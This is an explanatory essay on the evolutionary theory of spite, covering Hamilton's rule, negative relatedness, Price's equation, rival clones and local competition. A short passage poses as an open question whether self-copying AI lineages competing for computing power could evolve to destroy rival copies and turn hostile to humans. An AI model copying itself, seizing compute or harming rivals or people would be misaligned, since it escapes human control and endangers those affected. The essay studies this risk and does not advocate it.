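# Evolved spite toward rival lineages and what it implies for self-copying AI

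## What spite means in evolutionary theory

In evolutionary biology, spite is behaviour that lowers the lifetime reproductive success of both the individual that performs it and its target. The soldier larvae of some parasitoid wasps, insects whose young grow inside a living host, are a common example. Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter (2006), in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism*, describe how a single egg in a caterpillar multiplies into a brood of identical larvae, some of which become sterile soldiers that damage or kill the larvae of other broods in the same caterpillar.

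Spiteful behaviour can survive natural selection under some conditions, although at first glance selection should remove it. The theory of those conditions is an offshoot of the theory of altruism and needs only a few terms.

### Fitness, lineages and selection

Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, measure an individual's fitness by the number of its offspring that survive to adulthood. Counting survivors rather than births matters for harmful behaviour, because an animal that exhausts itself attacking its neighbours may produce fewer young but have more of them survive, since their competitors are gone.

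A heritable variant is a version of a trait that parents pass on to their offspring, such as a gene that makes its carriers more aggressive. Selection occurs when carriers and non-carriers differ in fitness, whether or not anyone intends or notices it. Suppose that 50 animals in a population of 100 carry a variant, and that carriers leave an average of 1.2 surviving offspring each while the others leave 0.8. The next generation has 60 carriers in 100, so the variant's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

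A lineage is the set of individuals that descend from one ancestor and still share its heritable traits. A clone is a lineage whose members are genetically identical, like the wasp larvae that develop from a single egg.

### Four kinds of social behaviour

Biologists sort social behaviour by its effect on the fitness of the actor and of the recipient:

| | Recipient's fitness rises | Recipient's fitness falls |
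|---|---|---|
| **Actor's fitness rises** | Mutual benefit | Selfish harm |
| **Actor's fitness falls** | Altruism | Spite |

The main difficulty has been telling spiteful harm from selfish harm, which benefits the actor. Male bowerbirds wreck the bowers that other males build to attract females. A corn earworm caterpillar that gets to an ear of maize first eats all later arrivals, even when there is enough food for two. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton, who founded this branch of the theory, classed both of these seemingly spiteful behaviours as selfish. The bowerbird gains matings over his rivals, and the caterpillar's habit may date from a time when ears of maize were too small to feed more than one caterpillar. Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001), in *Spite*, reviewed more than a dozen behaviours that other researchers had called spiteful, such as gulls killing their neighbours'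 chicks without eating them, and found a probable gain to the actor in nearly all of them.

Some biologists would rather classify an act by its immediate effects, so that a costly attack counts as spite even if the attacker's offspring later profit from it. Patel and colleagues reject this, and their reason seems a good one. If the actor comes out ahead in surviving offspring, the behaviour needs no special explanation. If the actor comes out behind, the behaviour can spread only through its effects on other individuals, and then it matters who those individuals are. (There is also a weak form of spite, which Foster and colleagues admit, in which the act costs the actor nothing and merely brings it no gain.)

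### Hamilton's rule

Altruism posed the same puzzle first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* quotes Charles Darwin's remark that a man ready to die for his comrades would often leave no offspring to inherit his nature. Darwin suggested that tribes with many such men would defeat other tribes. Hamilton's *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964) gave an answer that doesn't require competing tribes. Relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene can spread by making its carriers help their relatives.

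The condition for this is now called Hamilton's rule. Selection favours a social trait when

−C + RB > 0

where C is the cost to the actor's fitness, B is the effect on the recipient's fitness, and R is their relatedness, a measure of how likely the recipient is to share the actor's variant.

Hamilton's own example was the alarm call, which puts the calling bird in slightly more danger but spares its neighbour a larger danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bird loses one surviving offspring on average by calling and its brother gains three. R between full brothers is one half, so the sum is −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, which is positive, and calling spreads. If the brother gained only 1.5, the sum would be −0.25 and calling would die out. To break even, a brother must gain twice what the caller loses, a half-brother four times, and a cousin eight times. Between members of a clone R is one,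 so a gain equal to the loss breaks even.

If the act is instead harmful, so that the actor again loses one offspring but the recipient loses three, B is −3. If the victim is a brother, the sum is −1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −2.5. If the victim is a stranger with R = 0, the second term is zero and only the actor's loss remains, so the sum is −1. When C is positive and B is negative, the sum can rise above zero only if R is negative, so it isn't enough for the victim to be unrelated. At R = −0.5, R × B is +1.5 and the sum is +0.5, the same as for the brother who gains three.

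Negative relatedness means that the victim is less likely than a random member of the population to carry the actor's variant. Spite requires negative relatedness, but the harm must also be large compared with the cost. With the same cost and harm but R = −0.2, the sum is −0.4, and the behaviour disappears.

Researchers disagree about how much the rule explains. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017) notes that in its most general form the rule covers every case of natural selection, whether or not kinship is involved, and that this generality leaves room to doubt what it explains about social life. For spite, the rule specifies only which signs the three quantities must have. Researchers must then find out whether real populations ever meet those conditions.

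### How spite entered the theory

In 1964 Hamilton thought spiteful behaviours could not evolve. His paper includes a table of four kinds of behaviour, which labels behaviour that harms both the individual and its neighbours "counter-selected". This followed from how he measured relatedness, as the fraction of genes that two individuals had inherited from common ancestors. That fraction is one for members of a clone, falls towards zero for distant relatives, and cannot be negative.

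The change came with George Price, a chemist by training who left a job at IBM in his forties and took up evolutionary genetics in London. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, sets out the equation that Price devised. In its short form it is

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

where z is a trait, w is fitness, a bar marks an average and Δ marks the change over a generation. In words, the average of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. For the 100 animals above, let z be 1 for carriers and 0 for the rest. The covariance is 0.1, average fitness is 1, and the variant's share rises by 0.1, as it did when we simply counted heads.

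This equation has no term for common ancestry. A variant's share rises whenever its carriers leave more offspring on average than non-carriers, whether because carriers leave more or because non-carriers leave fewer. Suppose half the population carries the variant and everyone would normally leave one surviving offspring, but carriers attack non-carriers, and the fighting reduces carriers to 0.6 offspring each and non-carriers to 0.4. Every animal does worse than before, but the variant's share still rises by 0.1, which is the covariance of 0.05 divided by the average fitness of 0.5.

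In a 1970 paper, Hamilton rebuilt his theory on Price's equation. Relatedness became a statistical association between the genes of actor and recipient, which can be negative. In a passage that Frank quotes, Hamilton wrote that spite had not seemed possible in his earlier model, but that another line of reasoning had shown it could be selected, and that Price had reached the same conclusion independently. Foster and colleagues attribute Hamilton's change of mind to his discussions with Price.

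Hamilton showed that spite could evolve, but he didn't expect to see much of it. The actor must have negative relatedness to its victims and be able to tell them from everyone else, and the act must do the actor little or no harm. Negative relatedness is hard to achieve. An animal that spares its family and attacks everyone else is attacking nearly the whole population, so its victims are, genetically, about average. Its relatedness to them, R, is then only slightly below zero, and selection favors the attacks only if they do the animal very little harm. The American biologist E. O. Wilson, who discussed spite in his 1975 book *Sociobiology*, also thought it would be of little importance.

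Later work has partly moved away from this. In *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004), Gardner and West found the conditions for spite less restrictive than biologists had assumed, and Foster and colleagues argued that social insects already offered real cases. In *Altruism, Spite, and Greenbeards* (2010), West and Gardner listed whether spite exists in nature among the questions that had divided the field, but they thought recent work had resolved it.

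### Wilson's third party

Wilson's account of spite differed from Hamilton's. Where Hamilton looked at the victim, Wilson looked at a bystander. In a phrase that Lehmann and colleagues quote, spite can spread if it "causes a relative to prosper to a compensatory degree". Foster and colleagues write this as a version of Hamilton's rule with three parties:

C_A + C_R r_R < B_X r_X

The left side contains the fitness lost by the actor and the fitness lost by the victim, with the victim's loss weighted by the victim's relatedness to the actor. The right side contains the fitness gained by the third party, weighted by the third party's relatedness to the actor.

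Honeybee workers fit the formula. They cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers eat these eggs. For each nephew a worker destroys, the colony rears one more of the queen's sons, who is the worker's brother. Her relatedness is 0.15 to the nephew and 0.25 to the brother. She has almost no reproduction of her own to lose, so C_A is about zero. Because 0.15 < 0.25, selection favours eating the egg.

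On this account, there are two kinds of spite. Hamiltonian spite harms negatively related individuals, while Wilsonian spite may harm even a positively related nephew, provided that a closer relative gains. Lehmann and colleagues argue that fitness effects do not justify this distinction. They start from a population of constant size. If food or space limits the number of adults in the next generation, any place one family loses must go to another, and an act's effects on everyone's fitness, including the actor's, add up to zero.

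They illustrate this with two grey adults and two white adults that have two juveniles each, when only four of the juveniles can grow up. Suppose a grey adult gives up one of its juveniles to destroy both juveniles of a white adult. Three of the five remaining juveniles are grey, so the greys can expect to fill 2.4 of the four places instead of 2. Now suppose the grey adult instead gives up one juvenile to help the other grey adult, which then has five juveniles instead of two. Six of the ten juveniles are now grey, so the greys can again expect 2.4 places. The first act is harm and the second is help if we count juveniles, but both give the greys the same expected number of survivors.

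In the first case, the attacker's expected number of survivors falls from 1 to 0.8 and the victim's falls from 1 to 0, which makes the act spite. The number rises to 1.6 for both the other grey adult and the unharmed white adult. A drawback of harming rivals to help one's family is that some of the vacated places go to the victim's side.

Lehmann and colleagues divide everyone except the actor into a more related and a less related group. Because the effects sum to zero, the calculation needs only one of the groups. Using the more related group gives Wilson's condition, a positive relatedness times a gain, and using the less related group gives Hamilton's, a negative relatedness times a loss. The two conditions are equivalent, so a trait that meets one always meets the other. For example, a honeybee worker's relatedness to her nephew is positive when measured against the population at large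 and negative when measured against her brother, who takes the nephew's place.

This settles the question for fitness in populations with a maximum size. Lehmann and colleagues concede that the old distinction is probably still useful for describing what animals physically do to one another. Gardner and West argue that any distinction between the two forms depends on the scale of competition, meaning how much individuals compete with their neighbours rather than with the whole population.

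### Effect and motive

Evolutionary spite is defined by an action's effects, whatever the actor wants. The literature can be careless about this. Knowlton and Parker (1979), in *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, define a spiteful individual as one that harms itself "in order to" harm another more, which sounds like a purpose but is shorthand for an effect. Bacteria have no purposes, yet those that release toxins against other strains are among the proposed cases of evolutionary spite.

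Psychologists use the word "spite" differently. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, distinguish evolutionary spite, which they call extraordinarily rare, from psychological spite, in which harm is an end in itself. Punishment differs from psychological spite in motive, because its aim is to change the victim's future behaviour. The paper cites experiments in which chimpanzees mostly cut off a partner's food after the partner had stolen from them, whereas capuchin monkeys did so to partners who had more, regardless of how they had got it. The chimpanzees seem to have been punishing theft, while the capuchins seem to have been spiteful in the psychological sense.

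An actor's motive does not determine whether an act is spiteful in the evolutionary sense. A shopkeeper who burns down a hated competitor's shop and gains all the customers may have acted from pure malice, but if the extra income lets him raise more children, the act is selfish harm in evolutionary terms. The wasp soldier is spiteful in the evolutionary sense whether or not it has any thoughts or feelings.

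### Two questions about AI

Because the theory deals in effects, it can apply to anything that copies itself with heritable differences and competes for limited room, not just to genes or animals. AI systems could come to meet that description. An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with access to them can copy them exactly, including, in principle, the model itself. All copies that descend from the same weights would form a lineage, and if several lineages competed for limited computing power, selection could act on how their members treated one another. Would it favour copies that accept losses to damage a rival lineage's copies? Would it also make them hostile to humans, who carry no model's weights but may obstruct their access to the same resources?

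## How relatedness becomes negative

Relatedness compares the chance that two individuals share a variant with the population average. It is negative when they are less likely than average to share the variant, even though the chance itself can't be less than zero.

### A comparison with the average

Krupp and Maciejewski (2022), in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, give a common formula for the comparison:

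R = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

Q is the chance that actor and recipient carry the same variant, and Q̄ is the average of that chance over the population. The numerator determines the sign of R, and the denominator scales it so that a recipient who is certain to share the variant (Q = 1) has a relatedness of one in any population.

Suppose a recipient has a one in four chance of carrying the actor's variant. If a tenth of the population carries it, R is 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17. If a quarter carries it, R is zero, and if half carries it, R is −0.25/0.5, or −0.5. Only the rest of the population differs between these cases.

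In his doctoral thesis, *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, Gardner (2004) explains this with a geometric picture from the biologist Alan Grafen. When a recipient has extra offspring, the frequency of the actor's variant in the population moves towards its frequency in the recipient. The variant therefore becomes more common if its frequency is higher in the recipient than in the population, and less common if it is lower, even if the recipient passes on some copies. In that second case, the variant gains when the recipient does badly.

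Raw similarity, Q, is the wrong measure because it omits what happens after the harm. When room is limited, other individuals' offspring take the places that the victim's offspring would have had. The victim's offspring would have carried the variant with probability Q, and the newcomers carry it with probability Q̄, so each replacement adds Q̄ − Q copies of the variant on average. A biologist who used Q alone would score the destruction of a complete stranger (Q = 0) as zero and miss the carriers among the newcomers.

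Hamilton's 1964 measure was close to Q, and Gardner traces it to the coefficient of relationship that the geneticist Sewall Wright devised in 1922. Wright built the coefficient from correlations, which can be negative, but later biologists read it as a probability. The statistical measure that replaced it is the slope of the line fitted to a plot of recipients' genetic values against actors'. Relatedness is negative when that line slopes downwards.

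The formula has a ceiling of one but no floor, because the bottom line shrinks towards zero as Q̄ approaches one. (The average can include the actor itself or leave it out. This makes no difference in a large population, but in a population of N individuals, including the actor gives everyone else an average relatedness of −1/(N − 1), which is far from zero when N is small.)

### Rival clones

The formula becomes very simple for clones. Let a variant have share p in a large, well-mixed population, and let it make its carriers attack anyone who lacks it. A random member of the population shares a carrier's variant with chance p, so Q̄ = p. A victim never shares it, so Q = 0. Therefore

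R = (0 − p) / (1 − p) = −p / (1 − p)

*Greenbeards* (Gardner and West, 2010), a paper about genes that make their carriers treat carriers and non-carriers differently, derives the same result another way. Relatedness is measured relative to the population average, so it must average zero across the population. A carrier has a relatedness of one to the fraction p who are also carriers and R to the remaining 1 − p, so p × 1 + (1 − p) × R = 0, which gives the same R. When carriers make up 30% of the population, their relatedness to non-carriers is about −0.43. At 50% it is −1, so the variant benefits as much when a non-carrier loses one offspring as when a carrier gains one.

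In 1984 the biologist David Queller argued that Hamilton's rule couldn't account for variants of this kind, since they can spread in fully mixed populations, where an individual's relatedness to its average partner is zero. Gardner and West reply that the rule uses the actor's relatedness to those it actually affects. An attacker that spares carriers harms only non-carriers, to whom its relatedness is well below zero.

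Hamilton's rule now gives the condition for the attacks to spread. If the attacker loses C and the victim loses D, then B is −D, and −C + RB > 0 becomes

D / C > (1 − p) / p

The harm done per unit of cost must exceed the number of non-carriers per carrier.

| Share of the variant | Relatedness to non-carriers | Harm ÷ cost must exceed | The same, if the actor pays in every encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
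| 10% | −0.11 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | −9 | 1/9 | 1.11 |

The last column covers attackers that can't attack only those they can harm. A bacterium that releases a toxin to which its own kind is immune uses resources to make the toxin regardless of who is nearby. Gardner and West derive a threshold of 1/p for this case. Being unable to choose victims hardly matters to a rare variant, since nearly everyone it meets is a victim anyway. It matters a great deal to a common variant, which often wastes effort attacking neighbours that it can't hurt.

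The threshold of 1/9 means that an attacker could lose almost nine offspring for every one it destroys and the variant would still spread. Krupp and Maciejewski call harm in which the actor loses more than the victim extraordinary self-sacrifice. In their worked example, the actor harms a non-relative, and the neighbours who compete for the vacated room share the actor's variant with probability p. If p is 0.8, selection favours the harm even when the actor loses up to four times as much as the victim. If p is 0.2, the actor must lose less than a quarter as much as the victim. Both limits are p/(1 − p), the inverse of the threshold in the third column. When the actor bears a loss in every encounter, the threshold is never below one, so selection can't favour extraordinary self-sacrifice.

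### Counting copies

Counting copies gives the same condition without using relatedness. In a population of 1,000 copies, a lineage with 300 has a share of 0.3, so it must destroy more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, rivals for each copy it loses to increase its share. If it loses one copy and destroys three rivals, it has 299 of 996 copies, or 30.02%, but if it destroys only two, it has 299 of 997, or 29.99%.

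For the general case, let the lineage have n of N copies, lose c of them and destroy d rivals. Its share rises if

(n − c) / (N − c − d) > n / N

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves nd > (N − n)c, or d/c > (N − n)/n. Since n/N is p, the right-hand side is (1 − p)/p.

If the population grows back to 1,000 and every survivor is equally likely to fill a gap, losing one copy and destroying three rivals leaves four gaps. The lineage fills about 30% of them, which is 1.2 copies for the one it lost. If only two rivals are destroyed, there are three gaps, and the lineage gets back only 0.9 copies.

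Whether the first case counts as spite depends on whether we consider the individual copy or the whole lineage, though this choice doesn't affect whether the behaviour spreads. For the copy that died, the behaviour is spite, because nothing that happened afterwards could make up for its loss. For the lineage, which profits, it looks more like an investment. Lehmann and colleagues face the same question when they treat all of a parent's offspring as one unit. In a version of their model in which the young attack everyone except their siblings, selection favours the attacks only if the parent ends up with more surviving offspring, so they class the behaviour as selfish.

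### Why rare variants fail

The threshold is prohibitively high for a rare variant. If 1% of the population carries the variant, an attacker must do 99 times as much harm as it suffers, and if one in a million carries it, the attacker must do about a million times as much. The threshold is this high because an attack makes room for everyone, and nearly everyone is a non-carrier when the variant is rare.

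By contrast, Gardner and West show that a variant whose carriers help only one another can spread whatever its share of the population, as long as the recipient gains more fitness than the helper loses. A rare helper seldom meets another carrier, but it loses nothing until it does, and then the whole benefit goes to a carrier. A rare attacker constantly meets victims and loses fitness with each attack, while almost all the benefit goes to non-carriers.

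The share at which a harming variant breaks even is therefore a tipping point. Below it the variant declines, and above it the variant spreads until it takes over the population. If the harm is ten times the cost, the tipping point is one in eleven, or about 9%. A new variant starts with a single carrier, so selection works against it until it reaches that share.

Gardner and West answer that real populations are seldom well mixed. A variant that is very rare overall may be common in one patch, and if competition is local too, its share of that patch is what matters. For microbes there is also a more physical reason. *Social evolution in micro-organisms and a Trojan horse approach to medical intervention* explains that killers growing close together can build up an effective dose of toxin even when they are rare in the population as a whole.

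Another way out would be for attackers to meet non-carriers more often than chance. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, point out that spite always dies out in standard models of large, randomly mixing populations, but can spread if each type tends to meet the other type. Writing r for the strength of this tendency, they give the condition as r > c/b, where c is the cost to the actor and b the harm to the victim. The share of the spiteful type doesn't appear in this condition, which makes it look like a solution to the rarity problem. I doubt

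 it is much of one, because the condition takes for granted that members of both types have these encounters. If r were 0.2 and one attacker faced 999 peaceful individuals, each of the 999 would have to spend at least a fifth of its encounters with that attacker, which would then need about 200 times as many encounters as anyone else.

Fulker and colleagues' own model does not make this assumption. In their simulations, 50 agents repeatedly choose whom to visit, and in each encounter either agent can take away the other's benefit at a cost to itself. Agents learn to return to partners who have brought them benefits, and they occasionally copy the strategy of an agent that is doing better. Spiteful and peaceful agents both learn to visit peaceful ones, so the spiteful agents avoid one another. If the harm is large enough compared with the cost, spiteful agents earn a higher average payoff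 per encounter, and their strategy can spread from a single agent to the whole population even though the population as a whole does not meet the condition r > c/b.

The result depends on how agents judge success. When they copied those with the highest total payoff instead of the highest average payoff, spite quickly died out. Under a copying rule closer to biological reproduction, spite still emerged fairly often, but less reliably. So the rarity problem was shown for well-mixed populations, and it may not apply when members choose their partners.

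### Why common variants run out of victims

Above the tipping point, each attack becomes more valuable as the variant spreads, because carriers fill more of the gaps that victims leave. But fewer non-carriers remain to attack, so attackers can have the greatest advantage when carriers make up an intermediate share of the population.

Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, work this out for bacteria that produce a toxin. In their model, two cells drawn at random settle each patch. Producers always pay a growth cost c, and non-producers lose d if they share a patch with a producer. When the bacteria compete for resources across the whole population, a producer's fitness relative to the average is approximately

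1 + (1 − p)(pd − c)

The factor pd − c is positive when d/c exceeds 1/p, the threshold for attackers that lose c in every encounter. The factor 1 − p is the share of potential victims, which falls to zero as producers replace them.

With a cost of 0.01 and a harm of 0.1, one of the cases that Inglis and colleagues plot, the formula gives these values:

| Share of producers | Producer's fitness relative to the average |
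|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% below |
| 10% | equal |
| 55% | 2% above (the peak) |
| 90% | 0.8% above |
| 99% | 0.1% above |

When producers make up 99% of the population, the few remaining non-producers still have a fitness almost nine percentage points below that of producers. But a producer is barely fitter than the average bacterium, because nearly all the bacteria are now producers.

*Bacteriocins, spite and virulence* (Gardner, West and Buckling, 2004) applied similar reasoning to infections. Bacteriocins are toxins that bacteria use mainly against close competitors. According to the review *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, the prediction is that bacteria produce the most bacteriocin when relatedness within the infection is intermediate. If relatedness is low, too few of the producer's relatives are present to benefit, and if it is high, there are too few non-relatives to kill. Assuming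 that faster-growing parasites do more damage, the host should suffer least at intermediate relatedness, because that is when the bacteria kill one another most. Biologists have since tested these predictions in bacteria.

A harming variant that takes over completely also becomes hard to detect. Gardner and West note that carriers who attack only non-carriers will stop attacking once no non-carriers are left, while toxin producers will keep releasing a toxin that kills nobody. The scarcity of known examples is therefore weaker evidence against spite than it seems, though it is hard to say by how much.

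### The variant, not the family

All these calculations use the share of the variant that causes the harm, not overall family resemblance. Gardner and West stress that Hamilton's rule requires relatedness at the gene behind the behaviour, which may differ from relatedness over the rest of the genome. If two bacteria were identical except that only one had the gene for a toxin and for immunity to it, their relatedness at that gene would be negative. It would be one if both had the gene, even if they were otherwise very different.

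In a clone, the two measures normally agree because all members are identical. They differ when a mutation arises. Suppose only 30 of the 300 copies in the lineage above carry a new variant for attacking other lineages, and one of the 30 dies while destroying three rivals. The lineage's share rises, as before, from 30% to 30.02%, but the variant's share falls from 3% to 29 in 996, or 2.91%. The other 270 members get most of the lineage's gain without taking any of the risk. The variant's share would rise only if each lost copy destroyed more than 32 rivals. A large lineage therefore doesn't solve the rarity problem for a new variant within it.

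Conversely, if two lineages of 300 carried the same harming variant and spared each other, the variant's share would be 60%, and the threshold would drop from 2.33 to 0.67.

These measures are easy to confuse when reading experimental results. *Antagonistic interactions peak at intermediate genetic distance in clinical and laboratory strains* reports that bacteria inhibited each other most when they were neither close nor distant relatives. According to the paper, this is not the predicted peak, despite looking just like it, because the experimenters varied the genetic distance between strains and not the frequency of producers.

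### What bystanders gain

Harming one rival also helps every other rival. Suppose that lineages A, B and C have 300 copies each, and A loses one copy while destroying three of B's. Of the 896 copies left, A has 299, so its share rises from 33.33% to 33.37%. C, which did nothing, still has 300, and its share rises by four times as much, to 33.48%.

If the population grows back to 900, each lineage fills about 1.33 of the four gaps. A lost one copy, so its net gain is about 0.33, while C gains the full 1.33.

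The more lineages there are, the more of the benefit goes to bystanders. With k lineages of equal size, each has a share of 1/k, and the threshold (1 − p)/p becomes k − 1. With only two lineages, selection favors harming whenever the victim loses more than the actor does. With three, the victim must lose more than twice as much as the actor, and with a hundred, more than 99 times as much. Lehmann and colleagues likewise conclude that harming spreads when few lineages compete, and they suggest looking for it among parasites, since a host often contains only a few strains at a time.

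A's immediate gain is the same whether the victims belong to B or C, since A has the same negative relatedness to both. Over a longer campaign, however, the bystander's advantage grows. If A went on attacking B at the same rate, with no regrowth in the meantime, it would lose 100 copies in wiping B out. A would then have 200 of the remaining 500 copies, or 40%, which is a larger share than it started with, but C would have 60% and be one and a half times A's size. If A then destroyed C at the same rate, its remaining 100 copies would make up the whole population.

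### Spite as altruism

One can also describe spite as a form of altruism, because harming some individuals makes room for others. Patel and colleagues call the victims of a harmful act its primary recipients, and those who gain from the reduced competition its secondary recipients. The actor may also receive some of the gain, as a feedback benefit, but this is negligible in a large population.

In the example of the lineage with 300 of 1,000 copies, the actor loses one copy's worth of fitness, the primary recipients lose three in total, and the secondary recipients gain four in total. About 30% of the secondary recipients carry the actor's variant. If the act is treated as help to the secondary recipients, its net effect on the variant is −1 + 0.3 × 4 = 0.2, the same surplus found by counting gaps. If it is treated as harm to the primary recipients, the net effect is −1 + (−0.43) × (−3),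 or about 0.29. The second result is larger because the formula for R divides by 1 − Q̄, which is 0.7 here, and 0.2/0.7 is about 0.29. The two results always have the same sign because 1 − Q̄ is positive.

Lehmann and colleagues therefore count such a trait as spiteful towards less related individuals and altruistic towards more related ones. The altruism is wasteful because, in the example, 70% of the benefit goes to non-carriers, including the victims' surviving relatives. If the actor could have given all four places to its own lineage, the lineage would have gained three copies overall instead of 0.2.

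Describing the act as altruism also depends on new copies replacing those lost. If the population never grows back, the lineage's share still rises to 299 in 996, but only because there are fewer copies in total. None of the survivors has more offspring than it would have had anyway.

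## Small populations and local competition

How much harm a variant must do to spread depends on its share of the population, and in a small population even one individual makes up a large share. Several biologists concluded that selection could favour spite in very small populations even if attackers cannot tell relatives from strangers and harm whoever is nearest. Others reply that such harm is selfish rather than spiteful.

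### Harming everyone else

In a population of N, a single individual has a share of 1/N. Putting this into the share rule, −p/(1 − p), gives its average relatedness to everyone else, which Gardner also derives:

R = −1/(N − 1)

The harm to the victim must therefore be more than N − 1 times the harm to the actor. That means more than 9 times in a population of 10 and more than 999 times in a population of 1,000.

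Patel and colleagues trace the idea of indiscriminate spite to Hamilton's 1970 paper and name Grafen, Taylor, and Smead and Forber among those who later predicted it for small populations. Hamilton had doubts about spite partly because populations that small tend to die out. Gardner quotes him calling spite the "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree".

An invented example shows attacks above and below the threshold. Ten animals have 100 juveniles each, but only ten of the 1,000 juveniles can grow up, so each parent can expect one surviving offspring. One parent gives up one of its juveniles to destroy 20 of a randomly chosen neighbour's. The attacker then has 99 of the 979 remaining juveniles and can expect 1.011 survivors. Its victim can expect 0.82, and each of the eight bystanders 1.02. If the attacker destroys only five, it has 99 of 994 and can expect 0.996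 survivors.

The break-even point is nine juveniles, as the formula predicts. At that point, the attacker has as many surviving offspring as it would have had without attacking. Any harm large enough for selection to favour it leaves the attacker with more, so the harm is selfish.

### Where the negative relatedness comes from

Patel and colleagues prove this more generally. They write −C, B₁ and B₂ for the total effects on the fitness of the actor, the primary recipients (the victims) and the secondary recipients (those who gain). In a population of fixed size, these effects sum to zero:

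−C + B₁ + B₂ = 0

To find out whether the variant spreads, they multiply each effect by the chance that the affected individuals carry it. That chance is one for the actor, Q₁ for the victims and Q₂ for the secondary recipients, so the variant spreads if

−C + B₁Q₁ + B₂Q₂ > 0

The first equation gives B₂ = C − B₁. Substituting this into the second and dividing by 1 − Q₂ produces a form of Hamilton's rule:

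−C + [(Q₁ − Q₂) / (1 − Q₂)] × B₁ > 0

The fraction is the actor's relatedness to its victims, measured relative to those who take their places. If the actor picks its victims at random, they are as likely to carry the variant as the individuals it spares. Q₁ then equals Q₂, relatedness is zero, and the victims' loss drops out of the sum. The condition becomes −C > 0, so the actor itself must gain.

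Earlier papers found negative relatedness because they counted the actor among the secondary recipients, often without saying so. This has some justification, since the actor also benefits when competition falls. But the actor always shares its own variant, so including it makes the secondary recipients look slightly more similar to the actor than the victims are. Relatedness to the victims is then −1/(N − 1). The cost term now covers only the offspring that the actor gives up, and the feedback benefit moves to the term for effects on others.

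In the example with ten animals, the attacker gives up one juvenile, which is worth 0.01 of a surviving offspring. The 21 missing juveniles free 0.21 of a place, and a tenth of this, 0.021, returns to the attacker, for a net gain of 0.011. The older method counts a loss of 0.01 to the attacker and a benefit of 0.2/9, or about 0.022, from harming a negatively related neighbour. The total, 0.012, is slightly larger than 0.011 because the formula for relatedness rescales it. Both methods correctly predict that the behaviour spreads, but the older one treats the attack as a sacrifice even though the attacker gains from it.

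### Territories larger than their owners need

The best-known candidate for indiscriminate spite was the "super-territory". In 1977 Verner suggested that animals might hold more land than they can use in order to keep others off it, and Knowlton and Parker then modelled the idea as spite.

In Patel and colleagues' reworked model, a population of N individuals lives in several local groups. The members of each group compete for territory, breed and die, and some of their offspring then disperse to other groups at random. An individual that takes a larger territory has fewer offspring, because holding land takes effort. It also leaves less land for its group mates, so they have fewer offspring too. Because fewer offspring are born, all those across the population face less competition for territories in the next generation.

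If each additional unit of land lowers the owner's fecundity by a fixed amount f, the territory size at which selection stops is

1/(fN)

With f at 0.05, a value Patel and colleagues use in one of their plots, this comes to 2 units in a population of 10, 0.2 in a population of 100 and 0.02 in a population of 1,000. The owner's offspring get a smaller share of the benefit in a larger population, so it is better to take less.

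The number of offspring that disperse makes no difference to this result, because two effects of low dispersal cancel exactly. When few offspring disperse, group mates are relatives, which reduces the benefit of taking their land. But offspring that stay at home also compete with one another, which increases the benefit of suppressing the neighbours' offspring.

In this model, an individual is always at least as similar to its group mates as to members of other groups, so its relatedness to its victims is never negative. Large territories can therefore evolve only because they benefit their owners. When all offspring disperse, selection favors larger territories until the fecundity lost by taking a little more land equals the feedback benefit to the owner's offspring. Below that size, taking more land leaves the owner with more surviving offspring. Parker and Knowlton found the same equilibrium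 in 1980, so the reanalysis changes the explanation but not the prediction.

### Krupp's objection

The reanalysis depends on classifying harm by its total effect on the actor. In *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)*, Krupp had argued in 2013 for using only the primary effects, which are those the interaction itself has on the actor and its immediate recipients. Secondary recipients, he wrote, feel "the effects of the effects". By his standard, a territory that leaves both its owner and the neighbours with fewer offspring is spiteful, even if the owner's young benefit from it in the next generation.

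He has two main reasons. The first is that the categories disappear if one adds up too many effects, because all the effects together sum to zero and no act is then helpful or harmful overall. One has to single out the individuals whom the act directly affects. Separating the actor from everyone else isn't enough, because any act that harms the actor must benefit the others by the same total amount, whether it feeds them or poisons them.

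The second reason concerns what adaptations are for. A toxin's success depends on how well it fits its target, and it affects its victims much more strongly than the many bystanders who each gain a little room. Krupp's example is the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which makes molecules that gather iron for its neighbours as well as toxins that kill them. Both products can spread by raising the fitness of relatives and lowering that of non-relatives. But biologists have to distinguish the two to make the predictions that follow from theory: more of the iron-gathering molecules when competition is global and neighbours are closely related, and more of the toxins when competition is local and relatedness is intermediate.

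Patel and colleagues answer that classifying by total effects separates harm that requires recognizing relatives from harm that does not. Krupp's bacterial example does not count against this, because Patel and colleagues also treat the direct victims as a separate group, so a toxin still counts as harmful and an iron-gathering molecule as helpful. The example is a better objection to Lehmann and colleagues' view that spite and altruism are two descriptions of the same process.

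The two classifications give the same account of which variants spread, but they differ in what they call some of them, and therefore in whether spite requires recognition. Male fig wasps, for example, fight to the death over the females inside a single fig. Gardner treats this as spite if the males can recognise and spare their brothers, which nobody had tested when he wrote. Patel and colleagues regard it as extreme selfishness if the males can't. On their view, a biologist who finds costly harm without recognition should look for a benefit to the attacker.

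### The scale of competition

A population of 1,000 can behave like a population of ten if each member competes with only nine neighbours. This is the central idea of Gardner and West's 2004 paper, *Spite and the scale of competition*. Gardner makes the same argument in his thesis. He agrees with Hamilton that spite is restricted to tiny populations, but thinks the relevant population is the set of individuals who compete with one another, which can be tiny even when the species is numerous.

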